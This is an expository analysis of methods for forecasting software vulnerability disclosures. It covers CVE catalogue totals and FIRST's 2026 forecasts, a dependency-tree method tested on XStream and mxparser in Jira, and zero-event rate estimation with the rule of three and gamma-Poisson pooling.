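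The people who proposed these models also ran most of the early tests of them. Fabio Massacci and Viet Hung Nguyen ran an independent test in *An Empirical Methodology to Evaluate Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2014), using releases of popular web browsers. They judged each model by how well it fitted the existing records and predicted later ones. A straight line did best for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and logistic models did better after that. In an earlier study of browsers, the same two researchers found that the results also depended on what they counted as a vulnerability, and that flaws confirmed in vendors' advisories gave the steadiest fits.

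A straight line assumes the constant rate described in the previous section. Many AI packages put out several releases a year, so users will often have moved to a newer one before a logistic curve has any advantage over a straight line. However, the two studies did not test AI packages, and browsers are quite different software.

### Time series and reserved identifiers

For the whole catalogue, forecasters usually extend the past counts without any theory of how flaws come to light. The crudest method repeats last year's total. Exponential smoothing keeps a running level,

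ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

where yₜ is the newest count and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old counts lose their weight. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA models predict the next count from recent counts and recent forecast errors, often after replacing each count with its change from the one before.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) supplements past counts with reserved identifiers, which give a partial view of vulnerabilities yet to be published. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, releases the dates on which identifiers were assigned. The median lag from assignment to publication was 51 days, and the mean was 162 days because some entries took years, including one that took 17. Identifiers also carry serial numbers, so when CVE-2020-0100 appears, an outsider can infer that the 99 lower numbers exist too.

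The forecaster then needs the chance that an assigned but unpublished identifier will be published within the window. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 identifiers, 940 are published in the year of assignment, 54 in the next year, three in the year after, two in the year after that, and one never. An identifier still unpublished at the end of its year of assignment has a 54/59, or about 92%, chance of being published the next year, if it is ever published. This is the conditional survival calculation from the previous section, with publication as the event.

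Their fastest method borrowed from queueing theory:

E = (Q + λ) × P(W ≤ h)

Here E is the expected number of publications over the next h days, Q the number of identifiers already waiting, λ the number expected to join them in that time, and W the lag. With 6,000 waiting, 20,000 expected and 85% of lags shorter than a year, the forecast for the year is 22,100. The formula is rough because it gives an identifier assigned in the last week of the window the same 85% chance of publication as one assigned on the first day. Organisations reserve some identifiers that they never use, so Leverett and colleagues counted only recent identifiers in Q.

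They backtested their models on periods ending between September 2018 and September 2020. On their logarithmic error measure, the best model was typically off by about 17% one month ahead and 10% one quarter ahead, compared with about 23% and 16% for repeating the previous period's count. They reported that their forecasts one year ahead were within 3% of the true total on average.

The 3% figure is less reliable than the number of tests suggests, because the forecasts overlapped almost completely. They were made ten days apart and each covered a year, so together they drew on about three separate years. Those years also came after a jump in publication around 2017, and the best short-range models used only data from 2017 onwards. The result shows that yearly totals were predictable while recording practices were fairly stable. Reserved identifiers could not have been used to predict a sudden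 change many months ahead, because half of all entries are published within 51 days of getting an identifier.

### Why yearly totals are easier

Yearly totals are easier to forecast than monthly totals because organisations publish vulnerabilities in batches. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that 619 entries came out on 25 March 2026, against a daily average of about 170 in the first four months of the year. Patchstack, which covers WordPress plugins, supplied 248 of them. A batch that comes out a week late can make a monthly forecast badly wrong, but it usually still falls within the same year.

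Gamblin's weekly counts averaged 1,085 with a standard deviation of 346, or 32%. If weeks varied independently, the relative spread would shrink with the square root of their number, to about 15% for a month and 4% for a year. (Some of the weekly spread was really growth, so the true noise was smaller.)

Averaging removes only the variation that is independent from week to week. When a large CNA changes its practice, the counts for all later weeks shift in the same direction, and so does the yearly total. Growth can also stop without much warning. By the count in jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026), the total rose by more than 6,000 from 2020 to 2021, then fell by 591 the next year, when everyone expected it to keep rising.

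A long-range forecast can look better than it is when it predicts a running total. Leverett and colleagues discuss earlier work by Last, who forecast the total number of CVEs ever published, with a median error of 15% over 24 months. Most of a running total is already known when the forecast is made, so a modest percentage error can hide a large error in the number of new CVEs, which are the ones a patching team has to deal with.

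Counts for a single product are even harder to forecast. If disclosures arrived independently, a yearly count averaging 50,000 would have a standard deviation of √50,000, or about 224, less than half a percent of the average. A yearly count averaging four would have a standard deviation of two, half the average. No model can remove this noise, and disclosures that arrive in batches add to it. Many months have no disclosures, so percentage errors are undefined for those months. A review by Yasasin and colleagues, which Leverett and colleagues build on, found that ARIMA and Croston's method tended to do best for individual products. Croston's method forecasts the gaps between non-zero counts separately from their size. The review tested it only one to three months ahead.

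Models that forecast each product's vulnerabilities from its past counts lack the data to do so for new products. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent first released in late 2025, had 495 CVE entries in the first half of 2026, more than Oracle, Adobe or Apple, according to a list by vendor from the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. A per-product model fitted to 2025 would have had almost no data on OpenClaw.

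### FIRST's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Leverett now leads the forecasting team at FIRST. FIRST (2026) reported an average error of 7.48% for its yearly predictions for 2025 and 4.96% for the fourth quarter. The second figure is weaker evidence of forecasting skill because FIRST dated its fourth-quarter forecast 16 October, two weeks into the quarter.

About 48,000 vulnerabilities were published in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a count of 48,150 from the website CVE.ICU, and Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives 48,185.

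For 2026, FIRST's forecasting team switched to a new model, designed more to capture the range of possible outcomes than to predict a single number. On 11 February, FIRST published a median forecast of 59,427 vulnerabilities, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Press reports often gave the forecast as "50,000", the figure used in the earlier staffing example, but that was only a threshold FIRST expected the total to cross. Using the median, the team in that example, which reads one entry in fifty, would have planned for about 1,190 entries.

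FIRST called the range a confidence interval. Leverett and colleagues had earlier preferred the term "prediction interval" for a range meant to contain a future count, because such a range must account for the scatter of outcomes as well as uncertainty about their average. FIRST's range is very wide. A year earlier, FIRST had forecast a minimum of 51,299 vulnerabilities for 2026, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025*. The new lower bound was more than 20,000 below that.

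In FIRST's forecast for 2026, the upper bound was 1.98 times the median and the median was 1.98 times the lower bound, so the forecast looks like a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If it was one, it implied about a 10% chance that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities would be published in 2026, about a 30% chance that there would be fewer than in 2025, and only about a two in three chance that there would be more than 50,000. Yet FIRST stated without qualification in its release that 2026 would be the first year to pass 50,000. It also described its outlook as continued growth, although its medians for 2027 and 2028 were 51,018 and 53,289, both lower than for 2026.

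There was little evidence that the median forecast for 2026 improved on a naive baseline. Trend Micro's figures show the catalogue growing by about 20% from 2024 to 2025, and another year of 20% growth would have given about 58,000. The 7.48% error for 2025 is not evidence of an improvement either, because it belongs to the earlier forecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) attributed that result to the new model, but FIRST introduced that model with the 2026 edition.

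### Two baselines for one year

In May, Gamblin compared the first four months of 2026 with what he called FIRST's February forecast. He counted 20,293 entries, 46% more than the forecast of 13,873. He then fitted an exponential smoothing model to daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026 and projected 65,632 entries for the full year.

The monthly figures in Gamblin's comparison add up to 43,757 for the year, about 9% below the 2025 total. They cannot be a monthly breakdown of a forecast whose median was 59,427. FIRST's February release contains no monthly figures, and Gamblin's review doesn't mention the median, so neither explains the difference. The most likely explanation is that the monthly figures and the median came from different models. FIRST maintains public forecasting code, which Ecosyste.ms' *vuln4cast* lists as a set of simple quarterly and yearly models. A conventional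 model of that kind could have produced the monthly figures, while the new model produced the median.

Gamblin's 65,632 is 50% above the monthly series but only about 10% above the published February median. If that median is spread over the year in the same monthly pattern, it implies about 18,800 entries by the end of April. The actual count was 8% higher, so the February median was reasonably accurate in the spring.

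FIRST adopted the revised figure in a June update by Gamblin and Leverett. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) places the 46% excess next to the median of 59,427, so readers may connect the two numbers even though they have different baselines.

The revision was soon out of date too. The count of published CVEs passed 66,000 in September (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, 2026) and had reached 97,664 by the morning of 14 November, according to CVE.ICU.

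| Forecast for the whole of 2026 | Total | Excess by 14 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly series used in Gamblin's review | 43,757 | 123% |
| FIRST's February median | 59,427 | 64% |
| Gamblin's May projection | 65,632 | 49% |
| FIRST's June update | about 66,000 | 48% |

*Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that the total number of published vulnerabilities was above 100,000 by 25 November, more than double the 2025 total.

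Gamblin had said that his model's weak point was its assumption that publication would continue as it had up to April. He attributed the spring excess mainly to two organisations that were cataloguing more flaws, and expected part of it to level off. Instead the pace rose sharply. His model forecast 5,499 entries for August, but Google's analysts counted 10,740 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google's January figure was 18% higher than Gamblin's, so a difference in counting explains only a small part of that gap. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, listed 57,883 entries for the first eight months, or about 240 a day. Comparing that with CVE.ICU's November count suggests more than 500 a day since then, although the two sites may count slightly differently.

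The wide February interval has so far performed better than the May revision, which looked narrower. If the year had ended at exactly 100,000, the CRPS of the May projection would be its absolute error, about 34,400. The February forecast, treated as lognormal, would score better, at about 25,300, because it gave some probability to totals that large, even though its median was lower. But this is only one year, and an interval from 30,000 to 118,000 is little help in deciding how many people to hire.

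### From the catalogue to one component

Leverett and colleagues imagine a submarine that goes to sea carrying a vendor's product and cannot install patches for a year. Its operators would want to know how many vulnerabilities to expect in that product. They could estimate this from a forecast for the whole catalogue only if they also knew the product's share of the total, and shares change a lot.

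Suppose a serving engine had five of the 48,150 entries in 2025. If its share stayed the same and the 2026 total reached 100,000, it would have about ten that year. But Patchstack published 43% fewer entries in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, while the catalogue as a whole grew. Scaling up an estimate for the plugins that Patchstack covers would have moved it in the wrong direction. Even if ten were the right average for the engine, chance alone would put the count between 5 and 15 in about nine years out of ten. Cutting the error in the global total from 10% to 3% would change the engine's forecast by less than one disclosure.

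More entries also don't necessarily mean proportionally more work. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises the June update as finding that software producers were fixing more vulnerabilities in each release without releasing more often. A team that updates its serving engine once a month does about the same updating work whether the new version fixes one flaw or six.

Gamblin argued that the growth was almost entirely harmless. He called an entry actionable if CISA listed it as exploited or if EPSS gave it more than a 10% chance of exploitation. He expected 7,773 entries from GitHub between May and December and forecast that only 47 of them would be actionable. However, new entries have had little time to be exploited, so a count of known exploitation among them is censored and will tend to rise.

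Later evidence fits his view less well. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, whose figures Cornelißen cites, found that the share of vulnerabilities exploited had held steady at about 1.4%, so the number exploited grows with the catalogue. Disclosures of serious flaws also rose. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

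For someone who depends on one component, the total is most useful as a sign that rates estimated from older data may be out of date. If GitHub now publishes twice as many advisories for Python packages as it did in the period a library's record covers, a rate estimated from that record is probably too low. Growth in Python advisories is a better guide to the size of the correction than growth in the whole catalogue, which includes WordPress plugins, browsers and the Linux kernel.

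## Forecasting the next disclosure in a library and its dependencies

Budde and colleagues use the records of similar libraries to estimate how likely a new CVE is in a particular library. The Jira developers could not have got that probability for XStream 1.4.17 from a forecast for the whole CVE catalogue. The method fits a curve to past disclosures in each group of similar libraries, uses the curves to estimate a probability for every library in a dependency tree, and combines the results into one figure for the project. Budde and colleagues developed it on Java packages, and it appears not to have been tested on AI components.

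### Fitting a curve to each group

The data start with 1,255 CVEs of high or critical severity from the database of Snyk, a security company. These affect 36,040 versions of 768 Java libraries. For each CVE, Budde and colleagues count the days from the release of the last affected version to the CVE's publication, which they call the grace period. For CVE-2021-39139, the last affected version was XStream 1.4.17, released on 13 May 2021 according to XStream's release notes. OSV, an open vulnerability database, gives the CVE's publication date as 23 August (OSV's *CVE-2021-39139* (2021)), so the grace period was 102 days.

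A CVE can affect dozens of versions of a library, so it counts only toward the last affected version. If the library has parallel branches, such as versions 8.5 and 9.0 of the web server Tomcat, the CVE counts once for each affected branch.

Most libraries have no grace periods at all, and few have enough for a curve of their own. Budde and colleagues therefore pool libraries that they expect to be alike from a security point of view. They divide them by size, at 100,000 lines of the library's own code, and by whether the library's purpose is likely to expose it to a network. Measuring size requires the source code, and after this and other checks only 394 releases of 256 libraries remained:

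| | Up to 100,000 lines | More than 100,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely exposed to a network | 125 | 188 |
| Other | 41 | 40 |

The paper's abstract gives the larger numbers, 1,255 and 768, but the curves depend on these 394 releases.

Within each group, the method uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each grace period with a small bump and adds up the bumps. The area under the curve up to day t is F(t), roughly the share of grace periods that lasted t days or less. In the group of large exposed libraries, disclosures tended to come soonest after release, which Budde and colleagues attribute to more attention from researchers. Exposure seemed to make little difference among the smaller libraries.

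### From the curve to the dependency tree

For a library version that is a days old, the method estimates the probability of a CVE in the next n days as

p = F(a + n) − F(a)

One flaw in any component can be enough to expose the project, so the method treats the dependency tree as an attack tree in which every branching point means "or". If disclosures in different libraries are independent, the probability of at least one is

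P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

Budde and colleagues estimated the probability of a vulnerability disclosure in Jira's core library and its dependencies for the 45 days after each of two dates in 2021. The two components with the highest probabilities were XStream and mxparser, a small parser that XStream uses to read XML.

| Component | Age on 25 June | From 25 June | From 25 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
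| mxparser 1.2.1 | 15 weeks | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| XStream 1.4.17 | 6 weeks | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Everything else combined | | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Whole tree | | 0.096 | 0.158 |

The row for everything else follows from the other three. Jira's core library moved to a new version between the two dates, but its dependencies stayed the same, so almost all of the rise comes from mxparser and XStream being a month older. The tree covers only Jira's own core code and the branch that starts at XStream. Jira has many other dependencies, so the 0.158 is not an estimate for Jira as a whole. It also refers only to severe CVEs.

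The same reasoning gives a full curve over time. If the libraries are independent and Sᵢ(t) is the probability that library i has no CVE in the next t days, the probability that the whole tree has none is the product of the Sᵢ(t), and the tree's hazard is the sum of the libraries' hazards. Budde and colleagues recommend the full curve only for a few libraries, because the work their method requires grows exponentially as libraries are added. Independence avoids this growth because the product needs only one factor per library.

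### The Jira forecast and XStream's record

The 45-day window that began on 25 June closed on 9 August without a new XStream CVE. CVE-2021-39139 appeared on 23 August, within the 45-day window that began on 25 July. The method had given this second window the higher forecast, but a method with no skill would order two windows correctly half the time. The University of Trento's *ProSVED*, the project page for this research, nevertheless presents the case as a match between the method's advice and what happened.

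The developers could not have followed the advice to update in July, because no newer versions were available. Jira already used the newest XStream. Version 1.4.18 came out on 22 August, one day before OSV's publication date for the CVE, and MVNRepository, an index of Java packages, dates the next version of mxparser to 19 August. The forecast could have persuaded the developers to prepare to adopt the next XStream release immediately, which would have given them about a day's head start.

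MVNRepository also lists no vulnerabilities for either version of mxparser, the component with the higher forecast. One window without a CVE is little evidence against a forecast of 8.4%.

XStream's own release history provides a simple baseline:

| Version | Release date | Days until the next version | CVEs the next version fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4.13 | 6 September 2020 | 71 | 1 |
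| 1.4.14 | 16 November 2020 | 27 | 2 |
| 1.4.15 | 13 December 2020 | 90 | 11 |
| 1.4.16 | 13 March 2021 | 61 | 1 |
| 1.4.17 | 13 May 2021 | 101 | 14 |
| 1.4.18 | 22 August 2021 | 160 | 1 |

In the year before 25 July 2021, XStream had four releases that fixed CVEs. At that rate, the chance of another within 45 days was about 39%. Counting from the start of 2014, there were eight such releases, which gives a chance of about 12%. Both figures could have been calculated that July, and both are higher than 0.070. This baseline gave the better warning for XStream, but it can't give an estimate for libraries with no record of such releases.

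XStream's record may also have shaped the method's forecast for XStream. In a group of 188 releases, a probability of 0.070 corresponds to about 13 releases. The 11 CVEs that XStream fixed in March 2021 are all attributed to version 1.4.15, with grace periods of 90 days or slightly more. That is within the July forecast's age range of 72 to 117 days but outside the June forecast's range of 42 to 87. The dataset contains a release with 11 CVEs, the most of any, though the match could be a coincidence because only severe CVEs qualified. If the March batch is in the data as separate points, it could account for much of XStream's July figure and much of the rise since June. Using it would be legitimate, since those CVEs were public by July, but the curve would then depend less on similar libraries than it seems to.

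Including the August batch would be a problem, because a forecast for July must not use it. The paper's reference list dates the Snyk data 4 August 2021 but labels the entry 2022. If the earlier date is right, the data don't include the August CVEs. The maximum of 11 CVEs per release also suggests they are missing, since the August release fixed 14.

Mxparser's group has 125 releases, so the rise from 0.055 to 0.084 is a change from about 7 releases to about 10. A difference of three or four releases could easily be chance.

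Budde and colleagues say they validate their method by forecasting past events, but they report such forecasts only for Jira, a case they chose with hindsight. A convincing backtest would cover many projects, including libraries that never had a CVE.

### Two corrections to mxparser's 0.084

The formula F(a + n) − F(a) gives the share of all grace periods that end within the window. But mxparser 1.2.1 had already gone 136 days without a CVE by 25 July, so the method should divide this share by 1 − F(a), as in the earlier conditional survival formula.

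The paper does not give F(136) for mxparser's group. Assuming a value of 0.4 would raise the forecast from 0.084 to 0.084/0.6, or about 0.14. That correction may be too large, because the curve was still rising at that age and much of the area under it may have come later. Assuming 0.2 instead gives about 0.10.

This correction can be very large for old versions. Another component in the tree, xmlpull 1.1.3.1, came out in June 2003 and has a probability of 0.00078 before the correction. If 99% of grace periods in its group are shorter than 18 years (again an assumption), the conditional probability is 0.078, a hundred times as high. Budde and colleagues accept that their curves are less informative for versions more than about 15 months old. The curve has almost no data at such ages, so neither estimate is very reliable.

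The second correction works in the opposite direction and is much larger for mxparser. Every release in the data had a severe CVE, because Budde and colleagues selected releases that way. F(t) therefore reaches 1 eventually, as if every release were certain to be the last one affected by some severe CVE and only the date were unknown. Suppose that this happens to only a share q of releases. Out of all releases, a share q[F(a + n) − F(a)] have their CVE in the window, and 1 − qF(a) have had none by age a. The forecast becomes

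P = q[F(a + n) − F(a)] / [1 − qF(a)]

The table applies this to mxparser's 0.084. All the values of q and F(a) are assumptions.

| Share of releases that ever have a severe CVE (q) | If F(a) = 0.2 | If F(a) = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If q, the share of releases that ever have a severe CVE, is 5%, the forecast is about 0.004, a twentieth of the published figure, and the choice of F(a) barely matters. With F(a) at 0.4, the published figure would be right only if q were about 71%, which is hard to believe for ordinary libraries. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that only 21.6% of 1.08 million JavaScript packages had a known vulnerability anywhere in their dependency network. That figure covers packages instead of releases, in a different language, and some of the packages will have their first disclosure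 later, but it is still far below 71%.

Using one value of q for a whole group can also mislead. Each version of XStream from 1.4.13 to 1.4.20 was followed by a version that fixed a CVE, so q looks close to 1 for XStream. Nothing in mxparser's record so far suggests that its q is above zero. The method ranked mxparser as the greater risk, but a forecaster who considered each library's own history would probably have reversed the order.

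Errors of this size can change decisions when a dependency tree has many components. In a tree of 50 libraries, at least one severe CVE within 45 days is 99% likely if each library has a probability of 0.084, but 19% likely if each has a probability of 0.0043. The first figure would justify keeping people on constant standby, while the second might justify only a routine update schedule.

Selecting only releases that have had a CVE also makes grace periods look shorter than they are, particularly where many of the releases are recent. A dataset that closed in August 2021 could include a version released that January only if its CVE came within about seven months, so it left out versions with longer grace periods. Statisticians call this right truncation, and dividing by 1 − F(a) does not correct it.

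### Release dates as a clock

Maintainers often release a fix first and publish the CVE soon afterwards. The last affected version is then the one before the fix, and its grace period is the gap between the two releases plus a short delay. XStream 1.4.17, for example, had a grace period of 102 days, of which 101 were the gap between its release on 13 May and the next version's release on 22 August. The 102 days depend on when the maintainers released new versions and don't measure how long the flaw had been there.

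Two hypothetical libraries each have one disclosure a year on average and publish a fix with each CVE. The first also has a routine release every month, and the second has one every year. No grace period in the first library can be longer than a month, so a curve fitted to its record alone would give a 100% chance of a CVE within 45 days of a new release. For the second library, the figure would be about 12%. But if the flaws are old and present in every recent version, users of either library face the same risk, about 12%.

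Evidence from real packages suggests that most disclosed flaws are old. In *Original Sin of npm*, the median time from the first vulnerable release to the flaw's publication was about 71 months, with little difference between severity levels. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found an average of 2,104 days for Java libraries from the Apache Software Foundation. Both figures may be too high if databases mark old versions as affected without testing them, but even half that time would span many releases.

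How often the fix comes before the disclosure is less certain. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that the patched version was already out for vulnerabilities with a recorded disclosure date, which agrees with the studies of Maven described earlier. *CVE Breadcrumbs* found the reverse order, with a median of 99 days from disclosure to the first Apache version without the flaw. Some Apache files in that study came out years after a flaw they contained was disclosed, so the 99 days may partly measure how long projects keep old code with a known flaw. When the fix comes after the disclosure, the last affected version can be newer than the CVE, and the grace period is negative.

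Budde and colleagues conclude that updating a library "resets" its curve. Judging from the curves, they advise that updating within a month keeps the probability low and that updating after six months is of little use. Jira's history shows the weakness of this reasoning. Between late May and late June 2021, its developers moved from XStream 1.4.15 to 1.4.17. The update removed the 12 CVEs fixed in the two newer versions and reduced the elapsed time used by the method to six weeks, but 1.4.17 still contained the flaws in the August batch. NVD's *CVE-2021-39154*, the record for another of those flaws, lists every version before 1.4.18 as affected.

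For mxparser, the age the method uses is even further from the age of the code. Version 1.2.1 gets a high probability because it was only a few months old, but the method treats old code as new when it is copied into a package with a new name. The library's README, *io.github.x-stream:mxparser*, explains that mxparser is a copy of an older parser called Xpp3, whose original author had stopped responding. Some of the bugs fixed in the copy had been public for more than a decade.

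Updating still makes sense because a new release may fix undisclosed flaws, as version 1.4.18 did for one day before the flaws became public. But that benefit depends on what the new release fixes, and the age of the old release is at best a rough guide to that.

The clock also leaves out users of older versions. The 1,255 CVEs affected 36,040 versions, an average of at least 29 versions per CVE, but only the last one in each branch can contribute to a curve. For example, CVE-2021-39139 was disclosed 102 days after the release of XStream 1.4.17, 163 days after 1.4.16 and 253 days after 1.4.15, but only the 102-day interval can enter the fit. The curve therefore falls towards zero for old versions even though a new CVE usually affects them too.

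A better design would measure time by calendar date and treat the version's age as one feature among several. It could then compare users of old and new versions of the same library over the same months and test whether those who had updated went on to face fewer disclosures. Budde and colleagues suggest adding update frequency to the features that define the groups, which would at least separate libraries that release monthly from those that release yearly.

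### Disclosures that arrive together

Multiplying the probabilities of no disclosure is valid only if disclosures in different libraries are independent. Disclosures in XStream and mxparser, the two most likely sources in Jira's dependency tree, are clearly not independent. The build file for mxparser lists the XStream committers as its developers (Sonatype's *mxparser*). Version 1.2.1 of mxparser came out two days before the XStream release that changed the default parser, and version 1.2.2 came out three days before XStream 1.4.18. A researcher looking at how XStream reads hostile input might well examine both libraries, and the same few people would handle the reports.

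Shared code has a similar effect. Budde and colleagues point to two CVEs from 2021 that each affected three parallel branches of Tomcat, and suggest merging such branches into one to see how the forecasts change. The ProSVED page also criticises older formal models for assuming that a codebase is independent of its next version, although Budde and colleagues' paper assumes that libraries are independent of each other.

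For two libraries, assuming independence can cause only a small error compared with the corrections to the individual probabilities. Whatever the correlation, the probability of at least one disclosure is no lower than the larger individual probability and no higher than the sum of the two. For mxparser and XStream, that range is 0.084 to 0.154. Independence gives 0.148, and any positive correlation would make the true figure lower.

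Correlation between disclosures matters more in a larger dependency tree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one team maintains ten libraries in a project, each with a 5% chance of a disclosure this quarter. In one scenario, the disclosures are independent. In the other, there is a 10% chance that researchers audit all ten libraries. Each library has a 41% chance of a disclosure if the audit happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't, which still averages to 5%.

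| | Independent | Shared audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of libraries with a disclosure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one library | 40% | 19% |
| Four or more libraries | 0.1% | 6.4% |

A model that treats disclosures in different libraries as independent would predict twice as many quarters with some work to do as actually occur, and would miss nearly all of the quarters in which the team is overwhelmed. A team deciding how many people to keep available for emergencies should care more about the last row. Data on each library separately would not reveal the difference, because each library has the same record on average in both scenarios. The forecaster has to check whether disclosures in different libraries tend to fall in the same weeks.

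Disclosures also cluster within a single library. The five XStream releases from November 2020 to August 2021 fixed 29 CVEs, 25 of them in two releases. *Multiple Vulnerabilities Found in XStream* (2021), an alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, covered all 11 CVEs in the March batch. A model that treated those 11 as independent events would have given far too much weight to one episode.

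According to XStream's release notes, nearly all of these flaws arose when a program read hostile data with the library's default security settings. XStream relied on a list of forbidden data types, and researchers kept finding types that were missing from it. Version 1.4.18 replaced this with a list of permitted types, and the next three releases, up to November 2024, fixed only four CVEs. A maintainer reading the notes in August 2021 would have had reason to expect fewer disclosures, but the method could not account for the change because XStream stayed in the same group.

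The common cause also affects whether a CVE exposes a particular project. A program that had set up XStream's security framework properly was not exposed to the August flaws through the default list. Forecasting a CVE in XStream therefore did not imply that Jira would be exposed.

### Uses and alternatives

Despite its faults, the method gives a probability for a particular library, version and period, which a yearly total cannot. A team could use the ranking to decide which components to examine first, provided that the errors are similar across libraries, which is not the case for XStream and mxparser. Fitting the curves took a few minutes on a laptop, and each new forecast took seconds.

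The time dependency tree may be the part of the paper that depends least on its statistics. It is a graph that links each library version to its dependencies and to the next version of the same library. It can show, for example, that four successive versions of a project all use the same version of a parser. If a flaw appears in that parser, upgrading or downgrading to another of those versions won't help. A team can find such single points of failure without estimating any probabilities, and the same graph would work for a serving engine and its libraries if the package manager records exact versions.

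Later work has not settled whether the forecasts are accurate. The 2024 paper is a manuscript submitted to the computing publisher ACM, and the ProSVED page lists no journal or conference version. Paramitha returned to the method in her doctoral thesis, *Software Vulnerabilities in FOSS* (2025), but the abstract reports the same 1,255 CVEs and 768 libraries. Budde and colleagues asked for a replication in another language or with other Java libraries, but none seems to have appeared.

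In another part of her thesis, Paramitha tested five machine-learning tools that detect vulnerabilities and found that they performed worse when trained only on the data available at the time than when trained on everything known in retrospect. Those tools look for flaws in existing code, so the result does not apply directly to forecasts of disclosure dates, but it does show how much hindsight can inflate a method's measured performance in this field.

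*Characterizing Packages for Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) instead uses a large dataset of Maven packages to train classifiers that predict whether a vulnerability related to a package's dependencies will occur within 3, 6 or 12 months. Such classifiers need examples of packages where no vulnerability occurred, so they don't assume that every release will eventually have a CVE. They also don't have to assume that dependencies are independent, because they predict the outcome for the package as a whole. However, they predict only for fixed periods, and their probabilities would still need a calibration check. No one seems to have compared the two approaches on the same packages and dates.

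## Estimating rates when most components have no recorded vulnerability

Mxparser had no CVE of its own, so any forecast for it had to draw on the records of other libraries. Nearly all packages are in the same position. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) used data from early 2020 to check 748,026 JavaScript packages in npm and 94,671 Ruby packages in RubyGems against a database of known vulnerabilities. It reports that 0.22% of the npm packages and 0.4% of the RubyGems packages had a known vulnerability, although its own counts give about 0.34% for RubyGems. About a fifth of the npm reports concern malicious packages, so the share of npm packages with known ordinary flaws was smaller still.

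The pattern looks similar in Python, which most AI components use. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026) collected 5,995 reviewed GitHub advisories for Python packages and 878,162 project names from PyPI, the main Python package repository. Even if every advisory concerned a different project, fewer than 0.7% of projects would have one.

The few packages with a recorded vulnerability often have more than one. The 668 RubyGems vulnerabilities affected 321 packages, but would have affected about 666 if they had been spread at random. A single rate for all packages would therefore fit few of them well, and a rate estimated separately for each package would be zero for more than 99% of them.

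### Zero events and the rule of three

Dividing events by exposure time gives a rate of zero for any component with no disclosures, which implies a 0% chance of any future disclosure. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites the engineering reliability researchers Quigley and Revie, who object that assigning zero probability to unobserved failures is inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk.

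An upper limit on the rate is more informative. If disclosures arrive at a constant rate r, the chance of none in T years is exp(−rT). Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the disclosure rate of a component with no disclosures in 1.5 years is 2 a year (3 ÷ 1.5). A component that averaged two a year would have none in 1.5 years about 5% of the time. The record is therefore compatible with a chance of anywhere from 0% to 39% of at least one disclosure in the next 90 days.

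*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) discusses using the rule for many unobserved events at once, which requires wider limits. A team that wants to be 95% confident in its limits for 100 components together could replace 0.05 with 0.0005, which raises the limit for each component from 2 a year to about 5.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such side effects look more frequent than they are. A team that used the rule's upper limit as a forecast would also overestimate disclosures. It would predict 200 a year from 100 components that had each gone 18 months without one.

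The rule also assumes that people have looked for vulnerabilities. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when no adverse effects are reported, reviewers ask how thoroughly people looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A package may have no disclosures because nobody has examined it, and a formula based only on exposure time cannot reveal this.

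Together, the 100 components have 150 component-years without a disclosure. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their average rate is 3/150, or 0.02 disclosures per component per year, which is a hundredth of the limit for one component on its own. This limit applies only to the average, so a few of the 100 could have much higher rates.

### Gamma–Poisson pooling

Pooling combines a component's own record with the records of similar components. The usual method describes how rates vary across the group with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Its density at rate λ is proportional to

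λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. When the shape a is small, most components have rates close to zero and a few have high ones.

Suppose one component has had y disclosures in S years. If they arrive independently at rate λ, the probability of that record is proportional to λ^y × exp(−Sλ). Bayes' rule says to multiply this by the group's density:

λ^(a+y−1) × exp(−(b+S)λ)

The result is another gamma distribution, with a + y in place of a and b + S in place of b. Its mean is the pooled estimate of the component's rate:

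(a + y)/(b + S)

So using the group's records is equivalent to adding a events and b years of observation to the component's own record. The estimate is also a weighted average of the component's own rate, y/S, and the group's mean, a/b. The component's own rate has weight S/(b + S), which approaches 1 as the component's record gets longer.

For a forecast over the next h years, the analyst averages exp(−λh), the chance of no disclosure at rate λ, over this new distribution:

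P(at least one disclosure) = 1 − [(b + S)/(b + S + h)]^(a+y)

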